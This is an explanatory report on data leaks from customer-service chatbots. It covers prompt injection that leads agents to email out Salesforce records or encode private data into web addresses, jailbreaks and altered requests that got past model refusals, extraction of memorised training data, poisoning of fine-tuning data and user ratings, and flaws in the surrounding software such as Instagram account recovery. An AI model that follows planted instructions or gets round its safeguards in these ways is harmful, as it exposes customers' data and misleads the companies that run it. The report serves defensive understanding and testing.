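Zenity's two-part 2025 report *AgentFlayer* contains the best-documented demonstration of a confused deputy in customer service. In October 2024, Microsoft had released a video about a system that the consulting firm McKinsey built with Copilot Studio. The system read emails from clients, looked up their past work with the firm and forwarded each request to a suitable consultant, with no employee involved.

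Zenity, a security company, built a simplified replica with an inbox that anyone could write to, a file listing which employee handled which customer, a tool for looking up records in Salesforce (a widely used customer database), and a tool for sending email.

The attacker sent the replica four emails, each containing a prompt injection. The replica replied to the attacker's address with the names of its document sources after the first email and a list of its tools after the second. The attacker used this information to request the contents of the staff file in the third email and the customer records in Salesforce in the fourth, and the replica sent both.

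By Zenity's account, one reply held dozens of Salesforce records, as many as would fit in an email. Emptying a large database would therefore take many emails, although Zenity describes the result as the theft of the company's entire customer database. The staff file had about ten rows, and Zenity estimates that one email could have held about 100. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the replica was connected to a Salesforce test account, so no real customer lost anything. Zenity did not attack McKinsey's own system, which may have had protections that the replica lacked.

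The leak happened because two checks were missing. The Salesforce tool returned any customer's records regardless of who had written in, and the email tool could send to any address. The second omission is stranger, because the replica's job was to forward requests to colleagues and it had no reason to email anyone else. If ordinary code had restricted the email tool to staff addresses, the same injections might still have manipulated the model, but the records would have gone to an employee. In a later description of the demonstration, Zenity calls the agent misconfigured and says untrusted people could trigger it with privileged permissions.

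Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it on 13 March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated it critical and paid an $8,000 bounty. The injections stopped working after the fix. Microsoft didn't explain the fix, but Zenity's tests suggested that it was mainly a filter that recognises injections in incoming text and leaves the agent's permissions unchanged. Zenity expects differently worded emails to get through, though its report doesn't demonstrate one. Zenity sells protection for such agents, so it benefits from that conclusion, but David C, who has nothing to sell, also warns against relying on filters for known attack phrases.

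The number of vulnerable agents is uncertain. According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, a newsletter about Zenity's conference talk in August 2025, a scan found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the internet. Mitchell reports that these agents remain wide open to similar injections, but the newsletter's figure is a count of agents the team could find, and the newsletter does not say that anyone tested them all.

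### How reading turns into sending

Zenity's attacker wrote to the agent and received the answer. An attacker who instead plants text in a product review never sees the reply, so he needs another way to get the data out. He can use a web address, as in OWASP's example of an image whose address contains the private conversation.

The data can go after a question mark in the address, where websites put things like search terms. Once anything requests that address, the data appears in the log of the attacker's server. The request might come from the customer's browser loading an image, the customer clicking a link, or the model's tool for reading web pages.

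The attack works only if private data and the attacker's text are in the same context and the system can send data to an outside address. The shop's chatbot meets the first condition whenever it reads a planted review while helping a customer whose order it has looked up. It meets the second if it can open web pages or show images from any site. The flaw is then that no code checks whether the destination address should receive information about that customer.

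This route is hard to close piecemeal, as OpenAI's attempts in ChatGPT show. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes two attacks found by the security company Radware. In the earlier one, ShadowLeak, hidden text in an email caused ChatGPT's research agent to add details from the user's Gmail inbox to a web address and open it. The request left from OpenAI's servers, so a company's own network monitoring could not have spotted it. OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open only web addresses it had found, without changing them.

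Radware got round this with ZombieAgent, which it reported in September 2025. The planted email supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the stolen data by opening them in the right order. ChatGPT altered none of the addresses, so it complied with the new rule, which restricted what an address could contain but not which addresses ChatGPT chose to open. OpenAI fixed the flaw in mid-December 2025.

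An attacker can also get a company's data by having its ordinary messages sent to him. *Pwn the Enterprise* reports an attack on Einstein, Salesforce's AI assistant, in which the attacker typed instructions into a public web form that creates support cases. When a sales representative later asked Einstein about open cases, it changed the email addresses of the company's contacts to ones the attacker controlled, so the company's future messages to those contacts would have gone to him. In August 2025 Salesforce said its engineers were working on a fix. A planted review could do the same through the shop's tool for changing email addresses, if the tool did not ask the customer to confirm.

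### A leak chain tested on ChatGPT

*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (Yang, Na and Choi, May 2026) reports the success rates that people most often associate with this kind of leak. The rates come from only one of the study's two experiments.

That experiment tested whether instructions planted in a web page could divert a chatbot running on ChatGPT 5.3 from a user's request to summarise the page. With an older technique, in which the page falsely states that the summary is already finished, the chatbot followed the planted instructions in 4 of 136 attempts (3%). With a new technique, it followed them in 121 of 168 (72%). The new technique presents the user's request and the harmless start of the page as a worked example, then gives the attacker's task as the next one to do. It exploits the lack of a firm boundary between the request and the page in the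 chatbot's context.

The other experiment tested a complete leak on ChatGPT 5.2, with an invented user's date of birth stored in the chatbot's memory. The user asked for a summary of a web page containing text that was invisible in a browser but readable by the model. The hidden text sent the model to a second page containing a jailbreak, which was necessary because ChatGPT usually refuses to put personal details in web addresses. The model then opened an address that included the date of birth. The server logged all three requests within five seconds on 3 February 2026.

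The complete leak was a proof of concept, and the study gives no success rate for it. The 72% is the rate at which a page hijacked the task, so quoting it as the chance of losing data overstates the result. It also applies to a single request, worded in Korean, which the attacker had to predict. Small changes of tone affected whether the attack worked.

The log, though, is dated after OpenAI's fix for ZombieAgent. By then, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to add anything to an address, yet it added a date of birth. Either the rule didn't cover this route or the jailbreak overcame it. If the jailbreak overcame it, the rule depended at least partly on the model's behaviour, which an attacker can influence, rather than on a limit in code.

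### Text memorised in training

The remaining source of leaks is the model itself. Training a model to predict text also leaves it able to reproduce some passages of its training data word for word, particularly those that occur many times. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call recovering the text extraction. Extraction involves no document lookup or tool call, so neither a search filter nor a check in the order system can stop it.

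*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) is the classic study of extracting training data from a commercial chatbot. It distinguishes text that a model completes when given the preceding passage from text that an attacker can obtain without having the training data. Only the second kind matters to a shop, because an attacker who already had the records would not need the chatbot.

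In ordinary use, GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed to have memorised almost nothing. Researchers then found a prompt that made it stop answering like a chatbot and produce general internet-style text, and it reproduced training data 150 times as often. For $200, they recovered more than 10,000 passages, which they confirmed by finding matches at least 50 tokens long in a nine-terabyte collection of web text. The prompt did not work on any other commercial model they tried, and they published it only after giving OpenAI 90 days to respond. The lasting finding is that training a model to behave like a polite assistant can hide memorised text without removing it.

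Later commercial models had memorised far longer passages. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave four models the opening words of a book in August and September 2025 and repeatedly asked them to continue it. When a model refused, the researchers tried thousands of random misspellings and rearrangements of the request until one worked. These are the results for the first Harry Potter book.

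| Model | Altered requests needed | Share of the book recovered, nearly word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking, and most of the team's experiments with other books recovered 10% or less. The Harry Potter results are also weak evidence that a model would reveal a customer's order. The web contains many copies and quotations of a famous book, but the order exists in one private database, and a model cannot memorise a record that was never in its training data.

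A correct answer also does not prove that a model memorised anything. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that models can also reproduce text they have never seen if it is predictable. For example, a chatbot could correctly guess that a customer called Priya Nair has an email address made of her first name, a dot and her surname, without having seen the address. The paper proposes running the same test on similar text from outside the training data and counting only results that exceed that baseline.

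### When a company trains a model on its own chats

A shop faces this risk when it fine-tunes a model, which means training an existing model further on the shop's own examples. Old customer conversations are an obvious choice because they show how good staff answer, but they are full of personal details.

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, measured how much personal information an attacker can extract from a fine-tuned model. They took real medical and legal questions from Reddit, expanded them into longer chatbot conversations, and added invented names, email addresses, cities and dates of birth. They then fine-tuned models on these conversations and simulated an attacker who knows a person's name and tries to extract the person's other details.

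The attack gives the model an unfinished sentence about the person instead of asking for the email address. It then reads the probability of each possible next token and assembles the most likely complete addresses. On the medical data, 50 guesses from Qwen2.5-7B included the right email address for 15.9% of people, compared with 7.9% before fine-tuning. The difference roughly measures what the model learned from the conversations, since the 7.9% was guesswork. With only five guesses, fine-tuning raised the figure from 2.5% to 4.6%. The attack almost never found a date of birth.

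These gains are modest, but they grew with model size. When the attacker also knew a short summary of the person's symptoms, fine-tuning raised the success rate with five guesses by 4.8 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 points on the 14-billion-parameter model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, the success rate for emails rose from 5.5% to 13.2% when the attacker had 50 guesses and knew only the person's name. Nobody has shown how far the trend continues in the much larger models of late 2026.

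Customers cannot carry out this attack through the shop's chat window, because it shows only finished replies and not the probabilities the attack needs. People who can query the model directly can often get those probabilities. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) checked 14 companies that provide access to models and found that 13 supplied them or planned to. The potential attackers are therefore insiders, suppliers and anyone who obtains the shop's API key. At least one chatbot plugin has exposed such a key.

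How the shop prepares the conversations also affects what the model learns. This kind of training usually rewards the model only for predicting the chatbot's replies, so it learns most directly the details that the chatbot repeated. A reply confirming delivery to a full home address is therefore worse training material than one confirming delivery to "your usual address".

Removing personal details from the data before training is an obvious but imperfect precaution. Furukawa and Oprea used Presidio, a free tool that replaces names, dates and similar details with labels. It missed nearly half the mentions of places and mistook some medicine doses for dates of birth. The model trained on the cleaned data also used the labels in its own replies. When it should have used details the user had just supplied, its replies were free of stray labels in only 64.3% of medical cases and 84.8% of legal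 ones, compared with 100% for the model trained on the original data.

A shop rarely needs to risk training a model on real customer records, because the model can learn how to phrase an apology from invented ones and look up the real address when it needs it. An address in the order system stays behind an authorisation check, and the shop can delete it when the customer asks. Once the address has become part of a model, the shop can't restrict access to it or delete it unless it retrains the model without the address.

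## Identity checks and other flaws in the software around the model

The authorisation check on order 4418 works only if the shop has already established who is asking, a separate step called authentication. Customers usually log in with a password, and the chatbot relies on that login session. But a customer who has forgotten her password can't log in, so the shop must use other evidence to decide whether the account is hers. In 2026 Meta let a chatbot handle such cases on Instagram, and thieves used it to take over other people's accounts.

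### The Instagram takeovers

Meta announced its AI support assistant in December 2025 and promised to make account recovery "faster and simpler", according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers*. In March 2026, Meta said it was extending the assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, with the power to reset passwords, as 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports. Such help was needed because people who lost an Instagram account had long had no staff member to turn to, according to a Reuters story in Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026).

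*Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) describes one of the videos of the attack that hackers circulated at the end of May. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises where an internet connection comes from, to appear near the target's home. He then opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to add a new email address to the target's account. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address, the attacker typed the code into the chat, and a button for resetting the password appeared. TechCrunch, which published the article, confirmed that the mailbox shown in the video had received the code.

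The one-time code proved only that the person in the chat could read mail at the new address, so an attacker could pass this identity check by giving his own address. Meta's software needed to check whether the address already belonged to the account, and it did not. The location check added little, because anyone with a VPN and a rough idea of where the target lived could pass it.

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the start of the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, the day instructions began spreading widely on Telegram. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reports that Telegram users had been discussing the weakness since March. Either the thefts began earlier than Meta reported, or people discussed the method for weeks before using it.

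The Maine entry gives the number of people affected as 20,225, which is an upper bound. Meta explains in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, that it counted users who had no two-factor authentication, whose password someone had reset through the tool, and whose account an outsider had probably entered. Some may have been genuine owners recovering their own accounts. The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* gives the figure as "at least" 20,225 in one place and as an upper bound in another, and only the second matches Meta's explanation.

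The best-known victims were the US Space Force's chief master sergeant, the beauty retailer Sephora and the Obama White House, whose account had been dormant since 2017. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta confirms the White House hack but disputes that it involved this method. Many of the thieves wanted short usernames to sell. The hackers behind one video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars, Krebs on Security reports. Intruders could also have read an account's private messages, contact details and date of birth. Meta says it doesn't know what personal information, if any, they saw.

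### Whether two-factor authentication helped

Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Meta says that a thief who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned this on. The hackers who released the video also said that their method failed on protected accounts. They had no obvious reason to understate what it could do, so their statement gives Meta's claim some support.

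Other reports conflict with this. Engadget wrote, citing security researchers, that attackers could also take over accounts with two-factor authentication. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports that Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher and former Meta employee, says she lost a secondary account that had it, though thieves may have taken that account some other way. Meta's total of 20,225 can't settle the question because it includes only accounts without two-factor authentication.

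### What Meta fixed, and when

On Monday 1 June Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the issue was resolved. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Some of them said that Meta had only removed the button that opened the support chat, and that programs could still reach the service behind it. Android Authority repeats this claim.

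Meta wrote in its letter that on the day it identified the attack, it switched off the support tool and cancelled every reset link the faulty software had produced. It also made the owners of affected accounts prove their identity again. But it said it "will fix" the email check before relaunching the tool, which implies that the check was still faulty on 5 June, four days after Stone's statement. "Resolved" apparently meant that Meta had blocked access to the faulty software. The letter doesn't mention the claim about the button, and nobody outside Meta has shown that the later takeovers used the same flaw.

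### Persuasion or a missing check

Experts told Reuters that the attackers had persuaded the chatbot to reset accounts, and described the attack as prompt injection. Engin Kirda, a professor at Northeastern University, said that scams used to target people and now target AI agents. Ian Goldin similarly compared the assistant to gullible support staff.

In the letter, Meta says the tool "functioned as intended" and blames a bug in "a separate code path", which failed to check that the address supplied matched the one on the account. If Meta is right, the assistant correctly passed on a request for account recovery, and other software should have rejected the address.

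Willison (2026), who coined the term prompt injection, wrote that this case hardly qualifies as an example of it. He blamed the decision to let a support chatbot go through the whole recovery process in one step. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift told Reuters that Meta had given the model "privileged actions without privileged access controls". Malwarebytes' *Meta's AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) takes a middle position, treating the assistant as a confused deputy that had permission to change accounts but no proper way to verify their owners.

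The public evidence favours a missing check over prompt injection as the explanation. The attacker in the video makes a plain request, and nothing published shows that Meta had instructed the model to refuse it. Without such an instruction, an injection would have had nothing to override. Meta's wording still deserves some suspicion, because its lawyers chose where to draw the line between "the tool" and the "separate code path" when writing to officials who enforce consumer law. For someone who lost an account, the recovery system as a whole did not work as intended.

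The two explanations call for different tests. If the attackers persuaded the model, a tester should try many stories, repeat each one, report how often it works and start again whenever Meta updates the model. If a check was missing, the tester needs only two accounts and one request. She asks to recover the first account using the second account's email address, and a single message to that address proves the fault.

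The model might refuse a hundred times even if the recovery software has no identity check, so the tester should also send the mismatched address directly to that software. This test gives the same result every time, so engineers can run it automatically whenever they change the code.

Testers who only chatted with the bot could have found this flaw, since a plain request was enough to exploit it, but they would have had to look beyond the transcript. The transcript shows a user asking for help, receiving a code, entering it correctly and getting a reset button. A person or a second model grading only the transcript might well give it full marks, because it looks like good service.

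Several facts remain unknown outside Meta:

- Meta hasn't published the assistant's instructions. If they told the model to confirm ownership and it skipped that step when asked, then both the model and the code failed.
- The videos show successes. Nobody has published the number of failed attempts, so outsiders can't tell whether the wording of the request mattered.
- In the video the assistant sends a code and then shows a reset button, whereas Meta's letter describes a reset link sent by email. These may be two descriptions of one process or two separate weaknesses.

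Malwarebytes makes two further claims that would favour the first explanation, or at least complicate the second. It says some attackers got past stricter checks with fake videos of their targets, made from pictures on Instagram. It also says, citing the blog TheCyberSecGuru, that after the fix people were using a modified Instagram app to send the assistant hidden characters designed to manipulate it. Neither claim comes with evidence of how often the method worked.

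### Trusting the sender's address

Meta's flaw was a missing comparison in its own software. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, found a family of similar flaws in customer-service agents and presented them at DEF CON 34 in August. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, report that the work earned more than $50,000 in bounties over a few weekends, without automated scanning tools. They mostly leave out the names of the companies and models, and they don't say how many agents withstood the attacks. The bounties are good evidence that companies took the flaws seriously, but weak evidence of how common such flaws are.

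The simplest case is email, where the sender can put any name and address at the top of a message. Mail servers can test whether the sender's address is genuine, but some support agents ignored those tests and looked up the customer's account from the visible address. An attacker who faked a customer's address could then ask about that customer's bills or change her details.

The agent's answer would normally go to the real customer, which limits the damage, but in some cases the attacker could get copied in on the reply. So the software checked neither who had written the message nor who was entitled to read the answer.

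Even an email sent from a customer's own account is poor evidence of what the customer wants. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe an attack that uses the victim's automatic out-of-office reply to send the attacker's words to the support agent. The message comes from the victim's mail server, so it passes every authenticity check, although the victim never read or wrote the request. A company can prevent this by requiring customers to confirm important changes while logged in.

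Attackers can also exploit this trust in senders to take over the company's own accounts. Support inboxes receive password-reset codes for the services a company uses, such as its social media. In one attack, the attacker faked a message from such a service, with instructions for handling the next email from that sender. He then requested a real password reset, and the agent sent the code to his server. Verifying who sent the first message would have stopped this, as would a rule in code against contacting unknown addresses, which Zenity's replica also lacked.

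Attackers can fake the company's side of a conversation too. One support system displayed earlier messages quoted in emails as if they were separate messages from whoever they named. A customer could therefore type an approval that appeared to come from staff. In the researchers' example, the agent takes it as permission for a $4,200 refund. As with Kaya and colleagues' forged chat histories, the software accepted the customer's copy of the conversation without checking it against the company's record.

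### Two programs, one address

An email address passes through several programs, each with its own rules for reading it. The rules differ most on unusual addresses, such as those containing comments, which are legal but rarely used.

In one of De Ceukelaire's attacks, a message named two senders, the attacker and the victim. The program that tests authenticity approved the attacker's address. The agent's software then looked up the account for the victim's address and sent the answer to the attacker. Each program correctly handled the address it used, but nothing checked that both had used the same one.

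In another attack, the attacker identified himself with his own address, written in an unusual form. The agent's software pasted the address unchanged into a request to the account database. The database software read part of it as a second address and returned the victim's profile.

That is the mistake behind SQL injection, and programmers can prevent it completely. The software can read the address once, reject anything odd and pass on the result as a plain value. Using the account number from the login session, as in the lookup for order 4418, would be safer still.

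In a third case, the agent accepted a discount offer number from the customer and passed it to software that treated it as the location of a file. Nothing checked that the input looked like an offer number, so an attacker could upload a file containing an invented discount in place of a profile picture, then give the file's location as the offer number. The agent would read the discount as though the company had issued it.

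Staff who approve an agent's work can face the same problem. An email can contain both a formatted version, which people see, and a plain-text version, which software may read instead. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire show that the two can differ completely. Human approval is then a weak safeguard, because the staff member may see an ordinary password request while the agent has read hidden instructions and followed them in drafting its response.

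Many support systems give each case its own email address and number the cases in order. An attacker can write to a hundred consecutive addresses at once, without faking his own address, and his instructions will reach any conversation that is open. The software should accept a message only from someone who belongs to that case.

### Attempt limits and the telephone

One-time codes can be guessed because they are kept short enough to type. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so an attacker who gets three guesses has a three-in-a-million chance of success. The limit on guesses protects the code, provided that the attacker can't reset the count.

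One chat agent limited guesses at the verification code but counted them separately for each email address as the user typed it. The attacker got three more guesses by writing the same address in another valid form. This worked only because both forms led to the same account and the code stayed the same. The software should have counted guesses against the account or issued a new code each time.

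Companies often run a phone line alongside the chat, with separate software and a separate count of attempts. An attacker who reaches the limit in the chat can phone instead. If he reaches the limit there too, he may be able to start over by hanging up and calling again. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe three ways automated phone systems identify callers.

| What the phone system checks | How it fails |
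|---|---|
| The caller's number matches the one on the account | Callers can fake the number that the system sees |
| The caller knows a booking reference, a billing postcode or the last four digits of a US Social Security number | Some answers have few possible values, and a caller can keep guessing |
| The caller reads back a code sent to the account's email address | The code may be guessable, or stay the same from one call to the next |

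In one case, researchers took over an account by guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number. There are 10,000 possibilities, so if a phone line allowed three guesses per call, an attacker would need about 1,700 calls on average. That would take a person weeks, but a program could do it much faster. The line needs to count wrong answers against the account across all calls and channels.

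Testers can also automate calls. Willie Zhang's *For Prompt Injection, Press 1*, another DEF CON 34 presentation, describes an open-source tool that phones AI voice agents, speaks prepared attacks in a synthetic voice and analyses transcripts of the replies. The abstract includes no results, so it is unclear how well phone agents resist these attacks.

De Ceukelaire also planted false information in the pages that agents search for answers, which is a form of poisoning.

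### Eurostar's chatbot

Other flaws involve the chat session itself. Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners found four weaknesses in the website chatbot of the train operator Eurostar. He tested it under Eurostar's vulnerability disclosure programme, which invites outsiders to report flaws, and Pen Test Partners published the findings on 22 December 2025. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) quotes Donald's account at length.

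The customer's browser sent the whole conversation to Eurostar's server with every new message. A filter examined the newest message, and the server added a digital signature to it if it passed. But the server only checked the signature on the latest message, so Donald could send a harmless new message while changing an earlier one, which then went to the model unexamined. Checking every signature or keeping the conversation on the server would have prevented this.

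Getting past the filter did not by itself extract anything. The second weakness was the model's vulnerability to prompt injection, which Donald then used to make it reveal its name and system prompt.

The third flaw was in how the chat window displayed replies. Eurostar had instructed the model to write links in HTML, the language of web pages, and the window displayed whatever HTML the model returned. HTML can contain scripts, which are small programs that the browser runs. Once Donald could steer the model, he could make it return a script instead of a link to a help page. The chat window lacked a routine check that removes scripts from text before displaying it.

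In Donald's test, the script ran only in the tester's own browser, so it harmed nobody. The fourth weakness could have let it reach other people. The server accepted any text as a conversation's identifier, even a simple word. Donald did not test whether the server also let one person load another's conversation. If it did, an attacker could have left a script there for the next reader.

A fault in the display of replies had worse consequences for Lenovo. In August 2025, researchers reported that they could make Lena, its customer-service chatbot based on GPT-4, produce harmful code. According to the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), attackers could use this to steal session cookies, the small files that keep people logged in. Someone who steals a cookie may be able to use the victim's account without a password. Lenovo has since fixed the flaw.

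### The argument over Eurostar's flaws

In City AM's *Eurostar's new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar said that the chatbot was an experimental service with no access to other systems, and that customer data was never at risk because it sits behind a login. Donald agrees that the injection exposed no other customer's data.

A developer of the red-teaming tool Promptfoo, who writes as mldangelo, goes further and argues that most of the findings weren't vulnerabilities. In mldangelo's view, a vulnerability must let someone cross a security boundary and cause demonstrable harm. Steering a public help chatbot that has no tools only changes what it writes, and some companies publish their system prompts anyway. That leaves the unfiltered HTML, which is a minor web bug.

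This is a fair judgement of what Donald demonstrated, and Donald conceded in the post that the issues "weren't desperately serious". The definition is less useful to a company that intends to give its chatbot more powers. If someone connected a refund tool to Eurostar's chatbot, attackers could use the unsigned history to target refunds, even with no change to the faulty code. A tester can report the flaw separately from its present harm, so that whoever adds the tool knows about the flaw.

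The two sides also disagree about how Eurostar handled the report. Pen Test Partners emailed the report on 11 June 2025 and again on 18 June but got no answer. On 7 July, according to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, the firm contacted Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn. The head of security told the firm to use the disclosure programme, which it had already done. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced the programme and could find no record of the report.

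During these exchanges, Eurostar suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. Donald replied in the published account that blackmail requires a threat and that nobody had made one. In its comments in City AM, Eurostar didn't address the accusation, but said that it encourages responsible disclosure and that it "addressed promptly" any issues from early testing. That claim is hard to reconcile with the dates, unless Eurostar is counting from the day it located the report.

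It is also unclear how complete the fixes were. Willing writes that Pen Test Partners confirmed them before publishing, but also quotes Donald as not knowing whether Eurostar had fully fixed every issue.

### McHire's test account

Attackers can bypass the model. McDonald's franchisees in the United States screen job applicants through McHire, a website run by the hiring-chatbot company Paradox.ai, where applicants chat with a bot named Olivia. In mid-2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got into the system behind Olivia without manipulating its replies.

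They found a login page for Paradox.ai's staff and guessed the password of a test account. SecurityWeek reports that the username and password were both "123456". This made them administrators of a fictitious restaurant. They submitted an application to it and saw that the system fetched each application by its number. When they changed the number slightly, they got other applicants' details, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 64 Million McDonald's Job Applications at Risk* (2025).

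The weak password let the researchers in, but a second flaw did far more damage. The software did not check whether the administrator of one restaurant was allowed to see an application to another. Security engineers call this an insecure direct object reference. Tenable's travel chatbot had the same flaw, with reservation numbers instead of application numbers.

Krebs on Security (2025) reports that 64 million records were exposed, including names, email addresses and phone numbers. The number of people affected may well be smaller than the 64 million applicants some outlets reported, because one person can apply for several jobs. Communications of the ACM, citing news reports, says that home addresses and personality tests were also exposed. Paradox.ai says that no Social Security numbers were exposed and that its logs show no intruders other than the researchers, who viewed five chats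 containing candidates' information.

McDonald's said Paradox.ai fixed the problem the day the company learned of it. The test account had been idle since 2019, and Paradox.ai's annual security tests had all missed it. Paradox.ai had also passed two demanding security audits in 2019.

Krebs found other weak passwords at Paradox.ai. In June 2025, malware on the device of a company developer in Vietnam stole hundreds of them, including some the developer had used for large corporate clients' accounts. Paradox.ai says few were still valid and that it has required partners to use multi-factor authentication since 2020. Krebs doesn't report that anyone used the passwords to take applicants' data.

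### Salesloft Drift's stolen keys

Salesloft, a sales software company, provides a chat agent called Drift that companies connect to their customer databases. The connection uses an OAuth token, a digital key that lets one program use another without a password. When a company connected Drift to its Salesforce database, Salesloft therefore held a key to that database.

According to MWE's client alert *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens. From 8 to 18 August, they used the tokens to copy large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce databases. Google's security teams found that the attackers took customer accounts, support cases, user details and sales records, then searched them for passwords and for keys to other services (Larsen, Lin and colleagues,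 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*).

The attackers obtained the data by presenting stolen but valid tokens to Salesforce, without needing to message the Drift chatbot. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The failure was at Salesloft, which had not kept the tokens safe. Each token's permissions determined what data a thief could reach, as with the service accounts that turn chatbots into confused deputies.

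Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. The investigators first thought that only connections to Salesforce were affected, but on 28 August they reported that the attackers had also read email in a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. They advised companies to treat every token stored with Drift as stolen. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, but it has not published a total for the records or people involved.

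### How much a single flaw can release

| Incident | Check that failed | Part played by the model | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram, 2026 | The recovery address belongs to the account | Received the request and passed it on | At most 20,225 accounts |
| Eurostar, 2025 | The server approved every message in the history | Revealed its system prompt | No customer data |
| McHire, 2025 | The administrator may see this application | None | 64 million records within reach, five chats known to have been viewed |
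| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Only Salesloft could use the tokens it held | None | More than 700 organisations potentially affected |

Four incidents are too few to establish what share of all leaks start outside the model. The public record is also skewed toward large thefts, because companies often have to report those to the authorities but may never notice when a chatbot reveals one customer's address.

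There is still good reason to expect the largest leaks to come from the surrounding software, because a chatbot's reply can hold only so much data. Even Zenity's badly built replica leaked only a few dozen Salesforce records per email. A program that works through McHire's application numbers can keep collecting records until someone stops it. A stolen token gives a thief access to whole tables at a time, without having to manipulate a model.

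The chatbots still played a part in both breaches. Much of what McHire exposed was a store of applicants' chats with Olivia. The thieves could enter so many Salesforce databases because companies had connected them to Drift. Installing a chatbot usually creates a new archive of conversations and gives a supplier new access to company systems, however well the model resists manipulation.

A tester who used only the chat window could have missed the fault in either product. Finding McHire's required trying the staff login page and changing a number in a web request. A Drift client would have needed Salesloft's permission to test Salesloft's development platform, but it could have listed the tokens it had issued, checked what each one allowed, and cancelled those it no longer needed.

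## Retraining, poisoned knowledge and planted memories

The break-ins at McHire and Salesloft exposed data but didn't change what the chatbots told anyone. Other attackers want a chatbot to keep behaving differently after they leave. Talking to a deployed model does not train it, though people often imagine that someone can teach it bad habits this way.

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. The model uses them to produce a reply but does not change them. A chatbot can seem to learn because a customer's earlier messages stay in the context, but the next customer gets the same model.

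A lasting change to a chatbot has to be saved somewhere. Training can save it in the model's weights, or someone can put it in a document added to the knowledge base, the store that retrieval searches. The software can also save part of a conversation as a long-term memory or in the history of a support case.

| What changes | Who can write to it | When the change takes effect | How long it lasts |
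|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier and the shop; customers and web authors, if their text or ratings go into training | When the shop starts using the newly trained model | Until the company returns to an earlier version or retrains without the bad data |
| Knowledge base | Staff; anyone whose text the shop's software copies into it | At the store's next update | Until someone deletes the text and updates the store |
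| Memory or case history | The customer; anyone who can get text in front of the chatbot | At the next message or visit | Until someone deletes the entry or the case closes |

### Microsoft's Tay

Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter and two messaging apps in March 2016, probably did much to spread the idea that chatting with a chatbot retrains it. In less than a day, it was praising Hitler and abusing feminists. CNN (2016) reported that Tay picked up new language from the people who talked to it, but also that anyone could make it repeat a sentence by telling it to "repeat after me". Microsoft called the episode a coordinated attack.

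Tay is a weaker example of retraining than its reputation suggests. A sentence it repeated on command is no evidence that it had learned anything, and a screenshot doesn't show whether a tweet was repeated or learned. Tay also predates current chatbots by years. Today's suppliers collect conversations and ratings and train on them in batches, which gives them time to check the material first.

### Ratings as training data

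Many chatbots ask users to rate replies with a thumbs up or down, and some suppliers use the ratings to train later versions. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could exploit this. Because users can't write the model's replies, the simulated attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs up whenever it picks the false one. Training on these ratings makes the model more likely to make the false statement, even when a later user asks about the subject directly.

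The team trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated replies, of which 200 came from the attacker and promoted false claims about invented things, such as an animal called a wag. The model chose the false answer to multiple-choice questions 5% of the time before training and 65% afterwards. Its answers to open questions were much harder to change. With 2,000 ratings, the model went back to its original answers, and even when the attacker supplied half of 10,000 ratings, the false claims appeared in only 16% of replies.

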